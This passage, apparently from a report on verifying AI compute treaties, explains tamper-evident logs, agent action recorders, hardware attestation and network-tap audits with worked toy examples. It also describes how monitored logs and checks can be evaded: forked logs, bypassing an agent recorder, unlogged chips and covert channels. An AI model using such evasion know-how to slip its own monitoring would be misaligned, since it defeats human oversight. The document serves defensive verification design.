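The prover could later change the entry for job 4417 from 96,000 GPU-hours to 9,600, and someone who saw only the new version would have no reason to doubt it. A tamper-evident log makes such an edit detectable, though not impossible, by linking the records so that a change leaves a mismatch others can find.

### Hash chains

The simplest method, which Sharif's format for agent records also uses, links each record to the one before it. The logger computes

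h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

where H is a hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each h_i therefore depends on every record up to that point.

A toy function can stand in for SHA-256, which takes too long to compute by hand. It multiplies the first of two numbers by 3 and the second by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the logger has reduced each of eight job records to a two-digit number and starts the chain at 50. The first record's number is 12, so the first link is 34, the last two digits of 3 × 50 + 7 × 12 = 234. The edit to job 4417 changes its number from 71 to 41.

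| Job | Record | Chain value | Chain value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4412 | 12 | 34 | 34 |
| 4413 | 47 | 31 | 31 |
| 4414 | 33 | 24 | 24 |
| 4415 | 68 | 48 | 48 |
| 4416 | 25 | 19 | 19 |
| 4417 | 71, edited to 41 | 54 | 44 |
| 4418 | 58 | 68 | 38 |
| 4419 | 96 | 76 | 86 |

If the prover changes only the record, a reader who recomputes the sixth link gets 44 where the log has 54. The prover can correct that link, but must then correct every later link too, which changes the last one from 76 to 86. Anyone who wrote down "76" when the log had eight records can therefore detect the edit. Unlike SHA-256, the toy function gives no real security, since it is easy to find other records that also produce a final link of 76.

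No later link depends on the last record, job 4419, so the prover can change or delete it freely unless someone outside already holds the 76.

Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that job 4417 belongs to a log ending in 76, a reader needs every later entry. In a log of 80 million records, a random record has an average of 40 million entries after it, which take up about 1.3 gigabytes even if the log chains 32-byte hashes of the records.

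### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the proof by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one value remains. That value is the root. With the same eight records and the same toy function, the tree looks like this:

```
                      26
          20                      38
    65          75          72          46
 12    47    33    68    25    71    58    96
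4412  4413  4414  4415  4416  4417  4418  4419
```

Suppose the verifier already holds the root, 26. To prove that job 4417 is in the log, the prover hands over the record, its position and three other numbers: 25, 46 and 20. This is an *inclusion proof*. The verifier reduces the record to 71 and works upward:

1. 3 × 25 + 7 × 71 = 572, which gives 72.
2. 3 × 72 + 7 × 46 = 538, which gives 38.
3. 3 × 20 + 7 × 38 = 326, which gives 26, the root.

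The edited record would have given 62, then 08, then 16, and the check would have failed. All the verifier has learned about the other seven jobs is a few hashes.

Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records. A proof for eight records needs three hashes, and one for 10,000 needs 14. At 32 bytes each, 14 hashes take 448 bytes, which is the proof size Zhang reports for PunkGo at 10,000 entries. For 80 million records, the hashes alone take 864 bytes. Zhang also cites an older result by Crosby and Wallach, whose proof for a log of that size took about 3 KB, still far less than the chain's gigabyte.

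The verifier also needs to check that records have only been added to the log since it last looked. Suppose it saved the root, 64, when the log had six records, up to job 4417. A *consistency proof* from six records to eight consists of 20, 72 and 46. The verifier combines 20 and 72 to get the old root, 64. It then combines 72 and 46 to get 38, and 20 and 38 to get the new root, 26. Both calculations use the same 20 and 72 and give the correct roots, so the first six records are unchanged. With a real hash function, a prover who had edited one of those records could not find values that produced both roots. The size of this proof also grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

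### What the operator can still do

All these checks start from a root that the verifier trusts. If nobody outside has seen the original root, 26, the prover can edit job 4417, recompute the tree and sign the new root, 16. Every link will still fit, and the signature will be genuine because the prover holds the key.

The prover can also keep both versions, signing the one with 26 for one reader and the one with 16 for another. Cryptographers call this a *split view*, or equivocation. Each log passes every test, so neither reader can detect the split alone.

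The first defense is to publish checkpoints on a fixed schedule. A checkpoint contains the number of records, the root, the time and the prover's signature. If the prover must send one every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of records without contradicting a checkpoint it has already signed. A late checkpoint is also a warning sign, but someone has to monitor the schedule to notice it.

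A *witness* is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Witnesses never need to see the records, so outsiders can fill the role even when the records are secret. Readers refuse any checkpoint without enough countersignatures.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures on each checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, a split view takes at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. Requiring four of five signatures also allows one witness to be offline.

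Readers can also compare checkpoints directly, a practice called *gossip*. If two checkpoints cover the same number of records but have different roots, the prover's signatures on them prove that it cheated. If they cover different numbers, the readers can demand a consistency proof.

Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for much of this. A certificate is a signed file that browsers use to check which cryptographic key belongs to a website. Before public logs existed, a company that issued certificates could make a false one and show it only to its victim. Now issuers submit certificates to append-only Merkle logs, which return signed promises to include them. Major browsers reject most public certificates that lack these promises, and website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that nobody requested. According to Zhang, this system protects billions of certificates.

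Certificate Transparency logs reveal even tiny changes. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, left a log run by DigiCert unable to match its own published root. Outsiders noticed, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates. Gossip, in which a log's readers compare what it has shown them, has a weaker record. Zhang describes it as how Certificate Transparency detects split views, where a log shows different versions to different readers, but an IETF draft that specified it expired without becoming a standard. A treaty should not rely on readers to make these comparisons unless it requires them to.

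Under Certificate Transparency, browsers reject certificates that are missing from the logs, which makes those certificates nearly useless. Data centers lack this advantage because a GPU will run a job even if it isn't logged.

### Recorders built for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) presents a prototype that combines these structures to record each action an agent takes. Each record covers the proposed action, any policy checks and human approval, what ran, what changed, and where the agent's information, code and instructions came from. The prototype leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid logging it. Without that reasoning, a verifier would have a harder time learning what session 4409 was for.

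The recorder chains the events one by one and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of a hundred. It links the batches with R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1)), where M_t is the root of batch t. It publishes each 32-byte R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If an operator deletes a whole batch, the next published R_t no longer matches the value recomputed from the remaining batches.

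Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and added the defenses one at a time:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With roots published outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a forked log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 10% of cases the chain missed are those in which the last event was altered, as the theory predicts. The bottom row matters most for a treaty. The Merkle layer detects an edit because the changed event no longer matches the hash stored when the batch closed. An operator who also recomputed those hashes would in effect have created a fork, and forks went undetected until there was an outside copy of the roots. The 100% detection rate in the middle column therefore provides little assurance against a prover that controls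 its own machines.

The overhead was small. For each event, the full system added a median of about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at assumed prices. At one event a second, the 100-event batches would leave the operator 100 seconds to rewrite events before publication. These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads on one computer, but a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern.

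PunkGo puts all its records in a single tree. It takes longer per action, typically just under 1.3 milliseconds, though this includes checking the agent's permissions, and it handles about 400 actions a second. It can export its roots, but Zhang has not yet built the outside comparison that would reveal a split view.

A single copy of either recorder would be too slow for the whole example facility. If all of the facility's 200 million tokens a second came from agents that wrote 1,000 tokens per action, it would produce 200,000 actions a second. Recording them would take about ten copies of Agent Flight Recorder or 500 of PunkGo. The prover could run many logs in parallel and combine their roots in one larger tree, but the verifier would need to know how many logs to expect, or the prover could drop one without being detected.

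Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. An action that bypasses the recorder does not appear in the log, and an event suppressed before its batch closes leaves no gap. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can attest to its software, which would make bypassing it harder, but they have not built that version. The recorder also cannot guarantee the truth of anything written after an attacker takes over the machine. Under a treaty, this limitation applies from the first day because the suspected attacker runs the machine.

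A verifier also needs the original records to check them against the published roots. If the prover loses its stored copies, or claims to have lost them, the hashes prove only that something once existed. An agreement would have to treat a missing original as a violation.

### Who should countersign under a treaty

The cheapest arrangement is for the parties to countersign each other's checkpoints. China would sign and keep copies of checkpoints from American sites, and the United States would do the same for Chinese sites, so neither side would have to trust an outsider. If China is the only outside reader and keeps every checkpoint, an American prover cannot show different logs to different readers, and consistency proofs expose any rewriting.

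If the parties are in a dispute, China could withhold its signature and then claim that the American log has no valid checkpoints, or the American side could skip a checkpoint and insist that it sent one. A third country would see two governments blaming each other. The two parties could also agree to sign a false history and deceive everyone else.

An international body could settle who sent what and when, and other states could rely on its signature. But states would have to create and fund it, and both sides would have to accept its staff. As the sole witness, it would also be an obvious target, because anyone who stole its key or controlled its staff could help a prover maintain two histories. A budget dispute could also stop the signatures.

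Using several independent witnesses avoids both the deadlock and the single target. Suppose there are five witnesses, the United States, China and three institutions that both accept, and a log needs signatures from four of them. China could refuse to sign without halting the American log. An American prover that controlled its own government's witness would still have to corrupt two of the three neutral institutions to maintain a split view. The hard part is keeping the witnesses independent, because three institutions in allied countries that run the same software on the same company's servers might amount to one witness.

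A public blockchain takes this idea furthest. Bindschaedler and colleagues value it because the parties to a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Parties to a treaty can agree beforehand, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a transparency log or a timestamping service may then be cheaper and simpler. A small group of witnesses that includes both parties is probably the better choice. Countersigning takes almost no effort, so the parties have little reason to stop signing when neutral witnesses are added.

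### Signatures that must last for decades

A party might have to prove in 2045 what a rival's log contained in 2027, and the log's hashes and signatures can become insecure at different times. If SHA-256 remains secure, nobody can change a record and still match a known root hash. But someone who learns to forge the signatures can fabricate an old checkpoint with a different root. Genuine evidence also becomes less convincing, because an accused prover can claim that the verifier forged it.

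This risk became more concrete on December 2, 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the US agency that handles civilian cybersecurity. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies did not identify the affected systems. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the government nor the companies have said whether the discoveries break those systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

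In a separate release the same day, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. It warned that firmware signatures and keys built into hardware may be hard to update during a device's life. Equipment used to verify logging software would have this problem.

The NSA's accompanying guidance suggests which algorithms may be weak. It tells operators to look for several older methods, including most elliptic curves, a common basis for today's signatures. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA, an older scheme, and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) also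 concludes that some curves are no longer strong enough, but treats the risk as unknown. Google will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one 256-bit curve, P-256, in Chrome from March 15, 2027, though Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, notes that Google gave no explanation. The inference is plausible, but Matishak and Martin stress that the guidance does not call any of the listed algorithms broken or weakened.

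The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography standards, followed with a statement on December 3. NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organizations to move to those standards faster and promised an earlier schedule for retiring the old ones. The statement does not name any algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also observes that NIST seems to be expressing confidence only in relation to Anthropic's published work, not the discoveries companies disclosed privately.

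That published work concerns lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), outside cryptographers found that the new attack on the standard needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that the private discoveries are unrelated to the lattice work and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

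A treaty log that starts now should therefore avoid 256-bit curves, whatever the secret turns out to be. Agent Flight Recorder would need changing because it signs its anchors with an elliptic-curve scheme that Ethereum-style networks use with a 256-bit curve. RSA and P-384 could serve only briefly. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST had already decided in October to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030.

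ML-DSA is the obvious replacement. At its highest security level, a signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Signing each of session 4409's thousand records would use 4.6 megabytes, but signing one checkpoint an hour uses about 111 kilobytes a day. The outside cryptographers recommend choosing the highest level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. A witness could sign each checkpoint with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that a forger would have to defeat both. SLH-DSA is another NIST standard, and its security depends only on hash functions.

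*Re-timestamping* can keep old signatures useful as evidence after their algorithm is broken. Suppose the prover and witnesses signed the March checkpoint with RSA. In 2030, while RSA is still secure, the witnesses bundle the checkpoint with its signatures and the keys needed to check them, hash the bundle, and sign the hash and the date with ML-DSA. In 2036 someone learns to forge RSA signatures and produces a false March checkpoint. A reader can reject the forgery because only the genuine checkpoint has an ML-DSA signature from 2030, which shows that the checkpoint existed before RSA was broken. The witnesses must repeat the process before ML-DSA weakens.

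If a log's hash function is weakening, the prover has to hash the original records with a new function while the old hashes are still sound, and the verifier has to sample records to check that the old and new trees match. Signing the old root again would not help, because two different sets of records might share that root once the function is weak. Rehashing requires the original records, so both sides must plan to keep them, or at least access to them, for as long as the evidence matters.

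Re-timestamping works only if the parties act before the first forgery, and they may not know when that is. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newly found weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them. A rival's intelligence service could also keep a break secret for years. However, a verifier that has securely stored its own copy of a checkpoint since receiving it doesn't need the signature to check the log for itself. It can still compare the checkpoint's root with the prover's log in 2045, even if it can no longer convince anyone else where the root came from.

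## Hardware attestation: proving which software produced a record

A full set of countersignatures shows that the entry for job 4417 has not changed since March, but not which program wrote it. If the prover had run a logger modified to skip every tenth job, the log would pass the same tests as a complete one, because nobody altered it afterward. *Remote attestation*, in which the chip signs a statement identifying its software that someone elsewhere can check, partly solves this problem.

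### From a factory key to a signed report

Suppose the United States and China have both approved a logging program, and China wants to know whether a host computer at the American site is running it. A typical procedure has six steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker places a secret key inside the chip, where the chip's owner cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key.
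2. When the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running value called a measurement. This is *measured boot*.
3. China sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce.
5. China checks the certificate chain. It starts from a public key of the chip maker that it already holds, confirms that this key vouches for the chip's key, and confirms that the chip's key signed the report. It also checks that the maker has not revoked any of the certificates.
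6. China compares the measurement with the approved value.

The nonce prevents the prover from running the approved logger once, saving the signed report, and reusing it to answer later requests.

A measurement is a small hash chain. With the toy hash function used earlier for the log, the measurement starts again from 50. If the firmware reduces to 18, the operating system to 63 and the logger to 27, it becomes 76, then 69, then 96, which is the approved value. A modified logger with the number 28 would change the final value to 03, and a modified operating system with the number 64 would change it to 17, even with the correct logger. Running software can add to the measurement, but only restarting the machine can reset it.

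*Secure boot* is stricter, because the machine runs only system software that has an approved signature. Normally the chip maker decides what to approve. Baker and colleagues think that states may be able to transfer this power to a verifier.

The first piece of firmware has to be checked another way, since nothing earlier measures it. Malicious firmware could report a false measurement of itself, so inspectors might have to take apart a sample of chips and scan the memory that holds it. The approved values also need a trustworthy source. If the logger's code is public, each side can compile it and compute the hash. If the measurement also covers the prover's secret code, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides simulate a compliant startup together in a protected environment and record the result.

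### Tying the log's key to the logger

An attestation report describes a single moment, but a logger signs entries all year. To link those entries to the report, the logger can run in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The logger creates its signing key there, and the hardware includes a hash of the new public key in the attestation report. China checks the report and registers the key. Alternatively, the prover can store an existing key in encrypted form, and the hardware will decrypt it only if the measurement is 96. On a machine with the modified logger, the measurement would be 03, so the hardware would not decrypt the key.

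The signature on entry 4417 now shows both who owned the key and that the approved logger signed the entry, because only that logger could use the key. This reasoning fails if the logger will sign any line an administrator types or if it releases the key, so both sides should look for such functions before they approve the code. They also need a way to withdraw approval. If someone finds a flaw in version 3, the prover may prefer to keep running it, and China's checks will keep succeeding until China removes that version from its approved list.

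The prover might also switch to other software between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Challenges at random times would also help, but they may be impractical at a site with no outside connection.

### What a valid report proves

If the hardware is sound, a valid report proves that a chip holding a specific key signed the report after China chose the nonce, and that the chip had started specific software before signing.

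The attestation report does not show that the logger's inputs were true. An approved logger will copy a false purpose entered by a job's owner or a false GPU count sent by the scheduler.

A report also covers only the chip that signed it. The prover could run capabilities research on 10,000 GPUs that have no logger, enough to use the facility's whole allowance a second time, and every report China received would still be valid.

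Finally, the approved code may have flaws, and the measurement would not reveal them because it only identifies the program. Baker and colleagues note that security researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. But Linux has millions of lines of code, and a system built only for verification could have far fewer. Some programs that keep virtual machines apart have only tens of thousands of lines, which makes it more realistic to prove mathematically that they work as intended.

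The hardware may also be insecure. Researchers have published physical attacks on commercial trusted execution environments, which is a serious problem when the party suspected of cheating keeps the machine in its own building.

### Workload certificates

Even an approved logger depends on other software for facts about a job. Baker and colleagues propose getting the evidence from the AI chips and host processors that do the work. Secure boot would ensure that they run system software that issues a *workload certificate*, a signed statement of how a result was produced. The certificate for job 4417 might show that train.py trained base-7 on the dataset web-filtered-3 to produce the model with fingerprint 41bd…e652. The certificate for session 4409 could show which model generated the agent's output and from which input.

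When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where the weights and data will be stored in memory. The system software checks this declaration against the job's code and data. Inspecting only the cluster's output would not be enough, because a prover could hide a trained model's weights inside harmless-looking output. The software can run the checks immediately, or sign a record of the data for the verifier to test later in a protected environment. Similar tests then determine whether the model, data and code comply with the rule.

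A prover might delete an unfavorable certificate. To expose this, each chip could track how many certificates it has issued with a counter that can only increase. If the count is 212 and the prover submits 211 certificates, one is missing. The verifier would request the count with a fresh nonce so that the prover could not submit an old count. Chips could also limit their own functions until they receive confirmation that their latest certificates have arrived.

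Another way to cheat is to connect compliant chips to chips that issue no certificates, and run the undeclared work on those. Baker and colleagues propose that each compliant chip check that the other chips in its cluster hold certificates signed by the verifier.

Developers have released a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software. The full version still requires a solution to the problem of disguised weights and data.

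### A separate processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEGs, which would move the checking from the AI chip to a second chip, the guarantee processor. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign and encrypt it. Guarantee processors on many devices could combine their records into one claim, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs claims.

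The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking training above a limit. It might stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installs approved firmware every three months. The owner alone or a group of states could approve the firmware.

A log does not need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) argues that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because anyone cheating covertly wants to avoid leaving traces. Guarantees about future use do need the disabling enclosure, since a party could otherwise break the seal openly and keep using the chip.

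They compare four places to put the checking:

| Location | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Built into new AI chips or their circuit boards | Best security and access to data | Takes years and cannot protect existing chips |
| Added to existing hardware, such as a replacement network card | Works with installed chips | Easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip |
| Firmware on existing chips | Fast to deploy | Needs chip designers' help and is hard for outsiders to audit |
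| Software on host computers | Fast, and third parties can write it | Relies on the limited security of existing hardware |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEGs would displace unprotected ones from frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, this would happen between autumn 2030 and late 2034. They wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, and only the faster, weaker options could still meet that date.

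### What current chips support

Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have released or announced versions of *confidential computing*, the industry's term for running software in a trusted execution environment and attesting to it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used some of these versions in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy tools.

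In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that users can now obtain proof that nobody has tampered with the code, that the expected model has loaded and that both are running in an encrypted environment. But confidential computing was still typically impractical for large-scale training, or for inference with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights would fill at least 25 H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection would have to cover every chip and the links between them.

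Companies have their own reasons to improve this technology. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* describes a talk in which Ben Bucknall pointed out that users cannot reliably tell whether a developer has switched them to a different version of a model. Attestation could let them check. According to the AViD summary, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so that others can trace them to specific weights. An auditor could use the same tool to find out which model ran session 4409.

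For a domestic audit, features like these could soon be good enough. To fake a report, an AI company would have to defeat the chip maker's security, and the chip maker has little reason to help. The auditor would still have to trust the chip maker to be honest and to protect its keys. Checking where hardware came from is hard even for the largest buyers. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a presentation that included speakers from Google and Microsoft, said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but "can't do it alone".

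### Can rival states trust the same chip?

Between rival states, the chip maker may be on the prover's side. If Washington compelled Nvidia to certify a key that belongs to no real chip, an ordinary program at an American site could use it to sign fake attestation reports, and China would find nothing wrong with the certificate chain. Using Chinese chips would remove that worry, but the Americans would then worry that the chips might leak secrets. Such suspicion already affects trade. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the controversy in China over Nvidia's H20 chip as an early example of the trouble that controls built into chips can cause.

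Supporters of attestation reply that it is already common and that engineers can harden it. Baker and colleagues cite iPhones, on which people once routinely bypassed secure boot. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for several years. Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, states could have narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers within a few years.

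Existing chips have a poor security record, though. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Some hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing all the GPUs at the example facility would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

Cankaya's deeper objection is that a state cannot prove that a chip its rival might have influenced has no hidden flaw. Researchers have built a malicious circuit by changing the impurities in the silicon, without adding components or altering the layout. Cankaya considers such a change nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that none gives enough protection on its own. Cankaya and colleagues,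 describing that survey, add that nobody can patch such sabotage once the chips are in use.

Cankaya also draws on nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. They succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and one review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Much of that work concerned *information barriers*, devices that examine a warhead and reveal only whether it passed. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that a barrier moves the verification problem from the warhead to the barrier itself, because both sides must then confirm that it works and has no hidden functions. The paper proposes a method that does not require authenticating digital hardware. An attested GPU would do a similar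 job to an information barrier but is far more complicated.

The nuclear record also supports a more hopeful reading. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Baker's argument that preparation could make the problems of AI verification no harder than those nuclear arms control has managed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would put the security functions of FlexHEGs in a separate, open design so that rivals would not have to trust a commercial GPU. Both sides would have to justify every choice in the design, representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices.

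If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and the prover has slipped in 1,000 doctored ones, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

That figure is the chance of picking a doctored device, but the inspectors must also recognize it as doctored. If they recognize one in ten, the chance of catching the prover falls to about 10%. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspectors could find even subtle sabotage by stripping a chip layer by layer and scanning selected parts. Cankaya is much more pessimistic. Published work does not settle which view is right for a chip doctored by a major intelligence service.

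Sampling does not help against a flaw in the agreed design, because every chip would match that design. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of malicious circuits mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie take this danger seriously and mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

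Aarne and Petrie's best answer to the risk of a backdoored chip is to avoid relying on any one chip. Each device could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differ. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching flaw. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors, so they suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs.

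Like Aarne and Petrie, Cankaya wants processors made by rivals to check each other, but they disagree about where the checking should happen. Aarne and Petrie would do it in a sealed box beside the AI chips. Cankaya would use network taps and guarded equipment, and both sides would need to be able to inspect only the simple optical parts. Ilhan and colleagues are less pessimistic than Cankaya's use of their survey might suggest. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and think neutral verification bodies could help.

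Cankaya's argument is stronger if an agreement has to start soon. The AViD summary also concludes that attestation from inside a rival state's data center is unlikely to be enough on its own. But Cankaya's alternative has chip problems too. Cankaya wants states to be able to deploy it in weeks or months, yet acknowledges that hardening the supply chain for some of the processors can take years, even if only one state has to trust them. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online exchange about the design, a critic objects that both sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, to rule out hidden data centers. The respondent concedes this and calls tracking more a political problem than a technical one.

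## Committing to network traffic and re-running samples of it

Instructions and results pass through a limited number of fibers at the edge of a data center. As an alternative to trusted chips, Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a *secure gateway device* on those fibers. The device fingerprints the traffic and strips hidden signals from it, and neither side has to trust a processor that the other side supplied.

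### One request, from the cable to the audit

Suppose the agent in session 4409 asks its model how to set up job 4417. The agent's harness runs on an ordinary host. The model runs in a pod, a group of a few hundred GPUs with no connection to anything else except through a tapped link. In the version that Cankaya describes, the following happens:

1. The request crosses the link into the pod and the response comes back the same way, mixed with other users' traffic, file transfers and administrators' commands.
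2. The tap divides the stream of bytes into groups of packets and hashes each group, without interpreting the content.
3. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Both sides note when each one arrives.
4. The prover keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, which matches ranges of hashes to requests, responses and files.
5. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the bytes behind them.
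6. In a guarded audit room, each side's computers hash those bytes again and compare the results with the stored hashes. They then re-run the model on the recorded request. If it gives the recorded response, they check whether the work complied with the rule.

The groups of packets rarely line up with whole responses. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two responses are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers the whole first response and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover must provide both responses for the audit.

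Hashing packets in larger groups means fewer hashes to store but more work to re-run for each challenge. Very small groups would also expose the prover's secrets. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

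A prover fails the audit if it cannot produce bytes that match a challenged hash. A response that does not reproduce is more ambiguous, because the prover may have lied about the workload or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers disagree, the computers release no verdict and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations to negotiators. Audits will do little to deter cheating if a prover can blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, but the agreement will soon break down if the verifier treats every fault as cheating.

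### Glass that both sides can inspect

The simplest fiber splitter is two glass fibers with their cores fused together, so light entering one leaves through both. It contains no circuits in which anyone could hide a function, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier supplies the gateway processor that computes the hashes. Because this processor handles the prover's readable data, the prover needs to know that it sends out only the hashes. A splitter on the processor's output line gives the prover a copy of every transmission, which the prover can check against hashes computed from its own copy of the traffic.

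The verifier's processor might still hide information in the timing or shape of its light pulses, so the hashes pass through a device belonging to the prover, which reads them and retransmits them on its own schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the retransmitted signal to the verifier's processor for comparison. Each side relies only on its own chips, the glass, and the guards and inspectors who make sure nobody reroutes the cables.

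The prover could also try to smuggle information out in its ordinary traffic. Every packet has a header with addresses and bookkeeping numbers, and the sender's software can choose some of those numbers freely. The gateway overwrites the free fields, sets unused padding to zero and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It also keeps a table of the original values so connections continue to work.

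Some of the new values must be random, because outsiders could hijack connections if the values were predictable. But whoever chose the random values could hide a message in them. So the prover and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. If the prover committed to 1011 and the verifier to 0110, the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and gets 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before learning the other's number.

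### How many records to check

The odds work as they do when inspectors test a random sample of chips. Suppose a fraction p of the prover's records are false. A record drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all turn up genuine records with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the case of a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records and a verifier that makes 3,200 challenges:

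1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

With 10,000 challenges the chance would be 99.995%.

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A verifier can therefore audit a very large site with modest equipment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses an average request of 5,400 input tokens and 600 output tokens. At that length, 3,200 responses contain 1.9 million tokens, which the example facility generates in about a hundredth of a second.

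The 96% figure assumes that the prover committed to its records before the draw and could neither predict nor influence it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly requires a private, tamper-proof draw, because a prover who knew which responses the verifier would check could behave honestly in those alone. As with doctored chips, the chance of detection is lower if the check misses some of the false records drawn. The verifier also cannot sample activity that was never recorded.

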